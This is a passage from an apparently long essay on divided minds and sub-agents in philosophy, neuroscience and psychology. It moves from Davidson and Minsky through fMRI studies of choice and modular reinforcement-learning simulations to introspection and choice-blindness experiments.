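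These divisions overlap, so the same belief can belong to more than one, and Davidson says that a division need not contain a little agent. He also disagrees with the argument in the *Republic* that a conflict of desires is enough to require a division, because someone who weighs two desires against each other must already have brought both into the same part of the mind.

Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, argues that we can explain even the man on the tram without dividing his mind. The wish to move the branch causes his return indirectly, by making him ignore his principle, just as the gardener's hope causes the visit indirectly, by way of the flower. Henden thinks that familiar mechanisms can make a desire stronger than the person's judgement of it would warrant. For example, some attractive feature may catch his attention, or he may give in to relieve the discomfort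 of being torn. Saying that only a part of his mind controls him then adds nothing to the observation that his strongest motive conflicts with his judgement.

The philosopher John Heil also held that other models can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen defends Davidson against him in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. A further problem is that Davidson draws a boundary wherever reasons break down, so the boundary cannot explain the breakdown.

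Henden discusses two other philosophers who give the parts a larger role. For Sebastian Gardner, a part is a lasting cluster of beliefs and desires organised around a goal. A man at a party who has judged it better to stop drinking may have one cluster organised around pleasure and another around achievement. His desire for another drink joins the pleasure cluster and draws strength from it. Henden objects that if every desire belongs to some cluster, the desire to stop does too, so we still don't know why he has the drink. For David Pears, a part can plan. It might distract the man from his reasons for stopping or invent reasons for carrying on.

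Writers outside philosophy have more often divided the mind to explain why one person behaves so differently in different settings. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky is best known for describing the mind as a society of simple agents, none of which can think by itself. In *The Self* (2005), he also describes larger units, which he calls sub-personalities. His character Joan has a business self that favours the most profitable option, an ethical self that favours whatever suits her ideals, and a social self that favours whatever would please her friends. Her decision depends partly on which self is active. Each has some goals and resources of its own, but they share most of her skills and common-sense knowledge.

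Minsky adds that the goals of the active sub-personality may pass for those of the "genuine" person. If he is right, the woman may be sincere both when she tells her friend at dinner that she wants to volunteer and when she tells her manager on Monday that she wants more overtime.

Kenrick (2011), in *Subselves and the Modular Mind*, divides the mind into several systems, or modules, that evolved to deal with different problems our ancestors faced. One "subself" handles friendships and another handles danger, while others are for winning status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for children. Kenrick builds on the cognitive scientist Colin Martindale's argument that only one subself can be in charge at a time. A person's state also affects what she remembers. Someone who learns a stranger's name over an espresso will recall it more easily in another coffee shop than in a pub after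 a martini. So subselves might differ in which memories they can access as well as in their aims.

Kenrick gives the example of a person who drops a friend for never repaying a loan of thousands of dollars, but who would make very different calculations about a son. This is weak evidence for separate subselves, because someone with a single ranking that puts her son's welfare far above her friend's would treat the two just as differently.

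Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, attributes more to its parts than most of these theories do. Parts called exiles carry memories of painful events. Protectors try to keep those memories out of mind and to keep the person out of any situation that resembles the original one. Suppose the woman's parents punished her as a child for saying no. A therapist might describe one protector that makes her agree when her friend suggests volunteering, and another that leaves her exhausted by Saturday so that she has an excuse nobody will hold against her. The therapist would treat both as having beliefs that can change. If she can revisit the memories and see that refusing people is no longer dangerous, the protectors should relax.

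Controlled trials of the therapy are still few and small. Even a large, successful trial would show only that the therapy helps people. Patients may find it easier to talk about a shameful fear when they can attribute it to a part of themselves, whether or not that part exists.

### Degrees of agency

In these theories, a "part" can be anything from a momentary failure of reason to a planner with memories and fears. A part comes closer to being a sub-agent the more fully it meets four criteria:

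1. It has a goal of its own, which it promotes even when the person's other aims oppose it.
2. It acts on information of its own, which the rest of the mind lacks or does not use.
3. It reasons from ends to means, so it can favour a step that has no appeal in itself.
4. Its goal stays the same when the context changes.

All four are matters of degree. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 in the same room will work against each other all day, because each has its own sensor and its own target, which it keeps whatever the weather. Yet neither can do anything except switch itself on and off. Two processes in a person's head that worked like this would be sub-agents only to a very small degree, but they could still produce a lasting conflict.

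Many of the proposed parts share much of their information. Plato's parts share their perceptions, Davidson's overlap, and Minsky's have most of their knowledge in common. Recalling a name more easily over coffee shows that a person's recall varies with her state, but it is far from showing that she has two parts that know different things. The best candidates for parts with separate information are found in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, and there are very few such patients.

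The third criterion is hard to apply because a desire can use the whole person's intelligence. Price discusses Lorenz's example of a man who wants to smoke, although his reason forbids it, and who has to make a dull walk to the tobacconist's to get cigarettes. If his appetite can work out that the walk leads to a cigarette, it can plan, and it is close to being an agent. Plato may have thought that appetite can plan, since he calls it the money-loving part because money is the chief means of satisfying it.

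But Price also considers that appetite may win over the man's reason for a while, in which case his ordinary intelligence plans the trip. Lorenz denies that appetite can calculate at all. He thinks it has only the desire to smoke and a representation of how to get cigarettes that depends partly on the man's own judgement. An onlooker would see the same walk to the same shop in every case. So when someone pursues a forbidden cigarette with great ingenuity, we can't conclude that an ingenious part of him is responsible.

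### The button test

The essay behind the 2011 comment used several imaginary buttons to test whether a want stays stable across contexts. The green button removes a dieter's craving for a cookie. A red one would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach, but he would feel no urge to press it if there were no cookie in front of him. If someone took a cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset later that he had eaten one fewer.

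A child who wants to be an astronaut would react differently in each case. He would press a button that made him an astronaut. He would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the applications for astronaut school, he would be angry afterwards. According to the essay, a person can't negotiate with an urge like the dieter's any more than with a tornado.

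When the dieter presses the green button, he shows that he doesn't endorse the urge. This doesn't show whether his mind contains a sub-agent devoted to cookies, because he would be just as glad to get rid of one. The red button is more informative because it offers the same goal in an unfamiliar setting. A process that aimed at eating cookies would favour pressing it, provided it could understand what the button did, but a process that merely responds to the sight of a cookie would not.

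The child's wish passes every test, but it may simply be his own wish, and his mind may not be divided. A goal would be better evidence of a sub-agent if a person kept promoting it in different settings and in different ways, against his own considered judgement.

The 2011 commenter thought the buttons were something of a distraction, since nobody has one. Another reader raised the more realistic case of drug addiction, asking why addicts find it so hard to check themselves into rehabilitation if a craving is only an alien urge. The reader suspected that some unconscious parts of the mind have consistent preferences of their own. Someone replied that rehabilitation means a long time without the drug and probably a loss of social status, while the benefits come only later, when they count for less. This answer is reasonable, because pressing the green button involves no hardship, so an addict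 who puts off a miserable few months has not refused the same offer. It would be stronger evidence for the reader's suspicion if he turned down a quick and painless cure, or kept finding new ways around precautions he had sincerely set up himself.

Another respondent suggested that endorsed and alien desires lie on a continuum, and that many desires feel alien only because they interfere with something more important. He would never want to act on his desire to punch someone who had outbid him on eBay. But his desire to browse a website felt alien only when he had a job interview to prepare for, and he welcomed it again after the interview. If he is right, a person's answer to the green button may depend on what else he has to do that day.

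One reader objected to using the child's anger as evidence. He or she thought that anger at a frustrated goal is probably just a signal to other people, and shows only that the person consciously holds the goal. If so, the anger can't help identify goals the child doesn't know he has.

The woman can ask whether she would press the green button to remove her own wish to volunteer. If she cares about hungry people, she will refuse, because without the wish she might stop helping them. If she mainly wants to think of herself as generous, she will probably refuse too, because a generous person would not give up such a wish. If she dreads blame, she might instead ask for a button that removed the dread, and after pressing it she might no longer want to volunteer. She could therefore use the buttons to detect a wish that rests on fear, but not to tell sympathy from vanity.

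### Little people in the head

A homunculus, Latin for "little man", is an imaginary person inside the head who receives all sensory input and directs the muscles. Minsky quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning that a theory with such a person risks an infinite regress, since we can ask whether the little man has another little man in his own head. Minsky has a similar complaint about the everyday idea of a single Self. Saying that the Self looks out through the eyes, for example, doesn't explain how vision works.

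A theory with several little people is open to the same objection. Pears explains why a man takes another drink against his better judgement by supposing that a part of him wanted the drink and kept his judgement from interfering. Henden cites critics who reply that this puts rational parts inside irrational ones, or irrational parts inside rational ones, and so moves the puzzle down a level without solving it. Henden adds that the theory seems circular. The part is supposed to exist because a cautionary belief failed to prevent the drink, but it is also supposed to have made that belief fail, so it would have had to act before it existed.

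The usual answer is that the parts may be simpler than the whole. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, describes this as a leading approach to explaining the mind. It posits progressively "stupider" capacities until it reaches some that are not intelligent at all. Figdor rejects both the objection and the answer. She argues that attributing the same capacities to the parts as to the whole is not a fallacy, and that the homunculi in modern theories serve no useful purpose.

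Intelligent sub-agents can't explain why a mind is intelligent, because their own intelligence would also need explaining, but they might explain its conflicts. In the same way, a quarrel among directors can explain why a company keeps changing its policy, even though each director is as intelligent as the company. But we have independent evidence that directors exist, because we can meet them outside the boardroom. Anyone who claims that a mind contains intelligent sub-agents needs comparable evidence, and ordinary indecision does not provide it.

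We need less evidence to posit simple parts, though they are also less like agents. Much of the argument about "I want X" needs only parts as simple as the heater and the air conditioner. Suppose some process in the woman's brain merely makes her more likely to repeat remarks that have won approval before. That process could lead her to say "I want to volunteer on Saturdays" even though it has no plan to mislead her friend and no representation of what a food bank is.

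## How the brain compares options

The 2011 commenter listed the prefrontal cortex as one of the things that might be doing the wanting when a person says "I want X". People often talk about self-control as if the prefrontal cortex wanted one thing and the rest of the brain another. Neuroscientists have tested a version of this idea by scanning people's brains while they choose.

### Money now or money later

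In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum that would arrive at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates ranged from the day of the experiment to six weeks afterwards. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each part of the brain.

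Some regions were more active when one option was money that same day. They included the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex nearest the midline. Other regions were active during every choice, whatever the delay, and more active when the choice was hard. These included the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the head, and part of the parietal cortex, further back. This second group was more active than the first when participants turned down money that day to get more later, and about as active as the first when they took the money.

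The experimenters concluded that two systems compete to control such choices, and compared them to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable. Cohen told the Harvard News Office (2004) that the team's studies "illustrate that we are rarely of one mind". *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

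Even at face value, these results divide the prefrontal cortex itself rather than setting it against the rest of the brain. They link its medial part to the preference for immediate rewards and its lateral part to the preference for waiting for larger ones.

A simpler explanation is that the grasshopper regions track how much an option is worth to the person. Most people value money more if they can have it today, so these regions would be more active when money is available today, even if they track the worth of later money too. The 2004 team tried to rule this out by subtracting the effect of value, assuming that people discount money by a constant 7.5 per cent for each week of delay. But a constant rate leaves out any special weight that people give to today, and the team's own theory was that they do give it one. The correction could therefore have missed the part of value that mattered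 most.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, addressed this problem by estimating how steeply each of ten people discounted delayed money, then scanning them as they made choices. The immediate sum was the same in every choice, while the delayed sum varied in both size and delay. Activity in a region that responded only to immediate rewards should therefore not have varied with the delayed sum. Yet activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the delayed sum's value to that person. The 2004 team had assigned all three regions to the impatient system, which favors immediate rewards.

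This is good evidence against a system that values only the present, although ten people is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that a single system makes the choice, because other regions may influence these three. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a review of this research, found no agreement on what each region contributes to choices over time.

### Dieters and snacks

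Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, looked for such an influence in 37 people who said they were dieting. Each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The experimenters picked one food that the dieter had rated neutral on both, then asked whether the dieter would rather eat each of the others. Answers ran from "strong no" to "strong yes". At the end, the experimenters picked one of the choices at random and carried it out.

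Nineteen of the dieters were self-controllers, who turned down most of the foods they found tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, the stronger the preference for a food, the greater the activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobe near the midline. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

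The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, was more active when dieters resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. Its activity did not follow the foods' health ratings, which suggests that it does not contain a rival ranking of the foods by health. Hare and colleagues concluded that it adjusts the value signal in the ventromedial region so that the signal reflects health. They found only an indirect connection between activity in the two regions, through a third region.

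In this account, one region of the woman's prefrontal cortex scores her options on Saturday morning, and another affects whether the people at the food bank count towards the score. The account does not include a patient part of the brain that outvotes an impatient part.

The evidence for the adjustment is indirect. A scan can show that activity in two regions varies together, but not that one region changes the other. The experimenters also sorted the dieters by their choices in the scanner, so any signal that follows choices would probably reflect health in one group and not in the other. Stimulating a region is a better test of what it does. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* describes a stimulation experiment on a region well behind the prefrontal cortex, and suggests that this region helps people to wait by keeping their minds on their own future. If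 so, patience does not come from the prefrontal cortex alone.

### A common currency

Many neuroscientists explain results like these with the common-currency hypothesis, which says that the brain values every option on a single scale, whether it is a snack, a sum of money or a morning in bed, and then compares the values. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes a single scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choices. However, consistent choices fit such a scale whether or not the brain computes one. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry but may not know any.

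More direct evidence comes from monkeys that choose between juices. Experimenters use a monkey's choices to infer how much of one juice it values as much as a given amount of another. They then record single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* recounts that some cells respond to the value of a juice on offer, some to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and some to which juice it chooses. Electrically stimulating the area can bias the choice.

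Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex have given this idea less support. One is titled *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or inactivating the region as conflicting, and adds that researchers have found value signals in several other regions. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They describe an alternative view, in which the region represents how a task or environment works and the animal uses that representation to predict outcomes and their value.

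Hayden and Niv go further and doubt that the brain normally computes values at all. By "value" they mean a number that belongs to an option whatever else is on offer. In the study that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. This signal looks like the result of a comparison, so it can't be what the brain uses to make the comparison. Defenders of value computation can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to whatever is on offer. Some later studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence points the other way.

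A further difficulty is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, such as attention, will correlate with value. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* shows the size of this problem by comparing two models of how people choose. In one, a person judges what each option is worth as a whole, and in the other, the person compares the options one attribute at a time, for example amount against amount and delay against delay. When people chose between sooner and later rewards, the two models' measures of how strongly a person preferred one option had an average correlation of 0.66. Brain activity that fits the first model will therefore often fit the second too.

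Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, a monkey's neurons should respond in much the same way to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together as to a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this.

### Choosing without values

Brains could choose well without a common currency. Hayden and Niv use the example of honeybees looking for a place to build a hive. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, including size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, badly, then returns to the swarm and signals how good the site seems. Scouts recruit followers for their sites until one site wins. Most of the decision comes from this recruiting, so the swarm usually needs no overall assessment of any site.

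An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that becomes more likely to repeat whatever turns out better than expected may end up always taking the third action, so its probabilities of taking the four actions would be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but you can't tell from these probabilities that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

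Hayden and Niv think that people often learn which option to choose without learning the value of each. They cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Participants then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one from the second pair, although the other sometimes brought a reward and never a punishment. They had apparently learned to pick one option and avoid the other, and kept doing so when the alternatives changed. However, a brain that stored each option's value relative to its usual alternative would make the same mistake. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the brain using a single absolute scale of value than against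 it storing values at all.

If Hayden and Niv are right, the woman may have learned to say yes when friends suggest good causes, and to stay in bed when it's cold, without her brain ever working out what a Saturday at the food bank is worth to her. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but a value she first calculates when someone asks her a question wasn't guiding her earlier choices.

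### What a single scale would prove

Suppose instead that the common-currency hypothesis is correct, and the woman's brain scores all her options on one scale whenever she chooses. On Thursday evening, volunteering on Saturday might score 7 and resting 4. On Saturday morning, in a warm bed, volunteering might score 5 and resting 8. She has a ranking each time, but the rankings conflict, so no single utility function over these two outcomes fits both.

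Preferences can be circular even if the brain scores every option on a single scale. Suppose guilt lowers the candid woman's score for rest whenever the alternative is the food bank. Her choices can then run in a circle even though her brain picks the higher score every time. A utility function over the three Saturdays requires the score for rest to stay the same from one choice to the next, and finding a signal that predicts each choice separately doesn't show that it does.

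A shared signal would also be consistent with Premise 1, which does not require sympathy, tiredness and worry about money to each have their own scale or brain region. All three could contribute to the same score, much as taste and health did for the self-controllers.

### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect record of these scores would leave out part of what people mean by "want". *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not how pleasant she finds it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. His "wanting" is narrower than the everyday word and closest to an urge.

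Wanting a reward and enjoying it can occur separately. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek out food, even when they are starving. But if someone puts sugar in their mouths, their faces show the usual signs of pleasure. Addiction may involve the opposite combination, in which a person increasingly wants a drug that they enjoy less and less.

*Economic and social values in the brain* makes a related distinction between the value a person anticipates, the value that guides her decision and the value she experiences when the reward arrives. The woman may feel no pull towards the food bank on Saturday mornings and still enjoy every shift. When she says she wants to volunteer, she may be correctly predicting that enjoyment. In that case, an experimenter who measured only the pull would conclude that she was wrong about what she wanted, even though she was talking about the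 enjoyment.

### Three ways of choosing

Researchers also distinguish three systems that can drive a choice. The reflex-like Pavlovian system makes an animal approach pleasant things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. The habitual system stores how well actions have turned out and repeats those that went well. The goal-directed system uses knowledge of cause and effect to work out which action will have the best result.

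A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese illustrates the difference between habit and planning. If the cheese is then poisoned, a goal-directed rat that knows this will stop pressing. A rat acting from habit will carry on, because it has stored a high value for pressing but no record of what the pressing is for. The reflex-like system can be just as inflexible. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger arranged for food to move away from animals that approached it and towards animals that retreated, but the animals could not help approaching.

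The three systems can each pull the woman in a different direction. Suppose the food bank has moved to the other side of town. Her goal-directed system favours turning left out of her road, while her habitual system favours turning right, as she has done every Saturday for a year. Her reflex-like system draws her towards the smell of bread from the bakery on the corner.

The three systems could disagree like this even if they had all developed to serve the same ranking of outcomes, because each takes a different shortcut, or none. In this case, turning right was the best way to feed hungry people until the food bank moved, and the habit is now out of date. Conflict between habit and planning is therefore weaker evidence for Premise 1 than it seems. It is also weak evidence for sub-agents, since a habit that can't take account of its results does not reason about how to reach a goal.

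### A hidden utility function

The writer Luke Muehlhauser raised a more hopeful possibility, that people break the conditions for having a utility function only because three systems contribute to their choices. If people would reject the output of the reflex-like and habitual systems on reflection, the goal-directed system might hold something like a utility function, hidden by interference from the other two. Muehlhauser thought he might accept the goal-directed system's preferences as his values and dismiss the other systems as approximations that evolved because planning everything takes too much computation.

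The idea has some appeal in the case of the woman's wrong turn. She would happily disown the habit as soon as she noticed it, and nobody would say it revealed a secret preference for the old address.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody knew whether the goal-directed system uses a coherent utility function. A 1981 experiment by Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives reason to doubt that it does. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a deadly disease. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. Neither a reflex nor a habit could compare the consequences of unfamiliar policies, so the inconsistency seems to come from the goal-directed thinking that Muehlhauser hoped would be consistent. The evidence that orbitofrontal signals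 depend on the alternatives raises a similar doubt, since neuroscientists usually associate that region with goal-directed choice.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection, joking that someone would keep only the tidy system and then discover that love and friendship had been in the other two. Being drawn to a crying child is a fairly automatic response, and a person might endorse it more strongly than any of her plans. To decide which system holds her values, she would have to judge their outputs one by one, and she couldn't predict her judgments from how tidy a system is.

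The goal-directed system must also score the outcomes it predicts, and those scores change with the state of the body. Cheese is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, so even this system has no fixed score for cheese. That need not make the rat incoherent, since eating when hungry and eating when full can reasonably be counted as different outcomes.

### A learner made of several learners

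*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to offer a possible explanation of why evolution might have produced minds whose parts have different aims. Its co-authors include Cohen, who had said in 2004 that we are rarely of one mind. An earlier version, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), sets out the basic experiment.

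The simulated creature moves around a grid that contains four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, which fall slowly but constantly and rise when it finds the matching resource. It has to keep all four levels near a target of 5, so it can't settle in one place. It sees only the squares around it and has 30,000 steps to learn.

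Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs with roughly the same number of adjustable parameters. The unified learner received one reward based on how much each step improved its four internal levels overall. The modular design had four separate learners, each rewarded for improving just one level. All four saw the same surroundings and internal levels. Each learner scored every possible move, and the creature usually made the move with the highest total score.

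The unified learner needed a long period of random moves before it could do well, while the modular one did as well or better with almost none. A creature looking for water has to cross new ground, and the learner responsible for food can learn from the trip. Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the creature had met. The unified learner then became worse at managing the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular one was hardly affected. In the 2023 simulations, the modular design also performed well as the number of needs increased.

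A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, groups this work with models of how internal needs control behaviour, and describes the parts as sub-agents that compete over which action the creature takes. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the same advantages might explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

The simulations make it more plausible that a divided mind could be useful, and so that evolution might have favoured one. They can't show that it did, because they contain no data from people or animals. The experimenters also built the division in, so the results don't show that a unified learner would split into parts by itself. They compared the divided learner with one standard type of unified learner, and a better one might explore just as well.

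The modular creature's four learners have different aims, but it chooses a move by adding up their scores, which treats a point for water as worth the same as a point for food. It therefore has sub-agents, in a modest sense, and a common currency. Because it can rank its moves while having several aims, finding either the combined score or the four learners in its circuits would not rule out the other.

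## How people come to say "I want X"

Whatever the woman's brain computes when she chooses, she still has to turn her state of mind into a sentence. She might read the want off directly, as a driver reads a fuel gauge. Or she might infer it, as a driver with a broken gauge estimates the remaining fuel from the mileage. Such an inference can be right, but it depends on what else she knows and assumes. If the woman infers her wants, her ideas about herself and her situation will help shape the sentence, which makes Premise 2 easier to believe. If she reads them off directly, she may be able to tell sympathy from a wish for approval, contrary to Premise 3.

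### Explaining a choice

Psychologists have mostly studied a slightly different skill, explaining why one chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

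In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised how often students gave the related answer (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students could still remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

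Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the causes. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by comparing participants with outsiders. The participants read a file about a woman and rated her in four ways. The experimenters varied facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive, to measure how much each one affected the ratings. Participants then estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would influence their own judgments. The table shows how closely the participants' estimates correlated with the true effects and with the outsiders' guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

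| Rating | Correlation with true effects | Correlation with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | –0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did people who had never seen the file. Both groups made similar mistakes about the other ratings. Critics later objected that several of these studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and argued that a reanalysis of this one shows participants had some access to their own reasons.

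The finding closest to the woman's case comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson review. People are less likely to help someone in distress, such as a person who seems to be having an epileptic fit in the next room, when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. They may have been ashamed to admit it, but ignorance probably played a role, because people who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would have no effect. The woman could be equally unaware that her friend's presence at dinner affects how much she wants to volunteer.

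According to premise 3, introspection also cannot measure how much each process contributes. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of how clinical psychologists and stockbrokers weigh evidence. In every study that allowed the comparison, they found serious discrepancies between the weight these professionals said they gave each piece of evidence and the weight their judgments implied. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that almost all the studies also found some agreement, which they attributed to training, since stockbrokers are explicitly taught how much an earnings ratio should count. Nobody trains people to weigh sympathy against the fear of blame, so the woman's estimates would probably be worse than a stockbroker's, though not necessarily worthless.

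In a 2014 critical review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute many claims that unconscious influences shape decisions. They argue that experimenters often fail to test properly what people are aware of, for instance by asking about the wrong thing. The stocking study is a good example. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse. She will end up with the last pair, and she may know what rule she followed. If an interviewer asks whether position influenced her, she can reasonably say no. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that the effect might come from a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things she sees. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics who rely on this study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

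### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was very widely cited but led to no continuing programme of experiments. Hall and Johansson's group at Lund University in Sweden started one, using a technique borrowed from stage magic.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. On three of these occasions, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face they had rejected instead.

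Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

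Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, as when a man who had picked a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. But a few explanations still fitted the original choice. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say he had picked her because she smiled.

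A preference between two strangers' faces may be weak, so the group next tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some statements were about controversies in the news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. By the time participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off it, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

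Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

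The altered page was in effect false evidence about the participants' own opinions. It was reasonable for them to trust it, because people are more likely to tick the wrong box than to be given a form that changes their answers. The experimenter also read the altered answer back as a question ("so you do agree that...?"), which may have made it harder to disown. This explains why people accepted the reversal, but not why they found it so easy to argue for it.

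### Replications and traces of the first choice

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. Its wider effects on people's opinions are less consistent. An earlier Swedish study found that reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in a similar study in Argentina, conducted both in person and online.

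Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. They take this as a sign that people detect the swap unconsciously, which would mean that some trace of the original opinion survives and affects how the false one feels. But people may miss more swaps on questions they were already unsure about, which would also lower their average confidence in the altered answers.

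*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse of the original effect. When people reached the outcome they wanted by making the wrong movement, they rejected it with great confidence. They seem to have judged what they had chosen by the hand movement they had intended rather than by how much they liked the result. This is easier to explain if people work out what they chose from whatever clues they have.

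In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants were then much more likely to notice a swap. Their usual failure to notice therefore does not show that they have no access to their choices, since careful attention can recover a good deal. But describing a choice at length may help a person remember which face she picked without helping her understand why she picked it.

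False feedback can also change what people want. Taya and colleagues describe earlier findings that people come to like an option they rejected more after an experimenter presents it as their choice. In a study that used abstract patterns as well as faces, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. So a man who says "I like her" about a face he rejected may now like her, even though he is wrong about having chosen her. Similarly, if the woman tells her friend often enough that she wants to volunteer, she may come to want it more than she did when she first said so.

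### The speaking hemisphere

The most dramatic cases of people wrongly explaining their actions come from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres. Each hemisphere controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what the eyes see on that side. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech. After the operation, each hemisphere can therefore have information that the other lacks.

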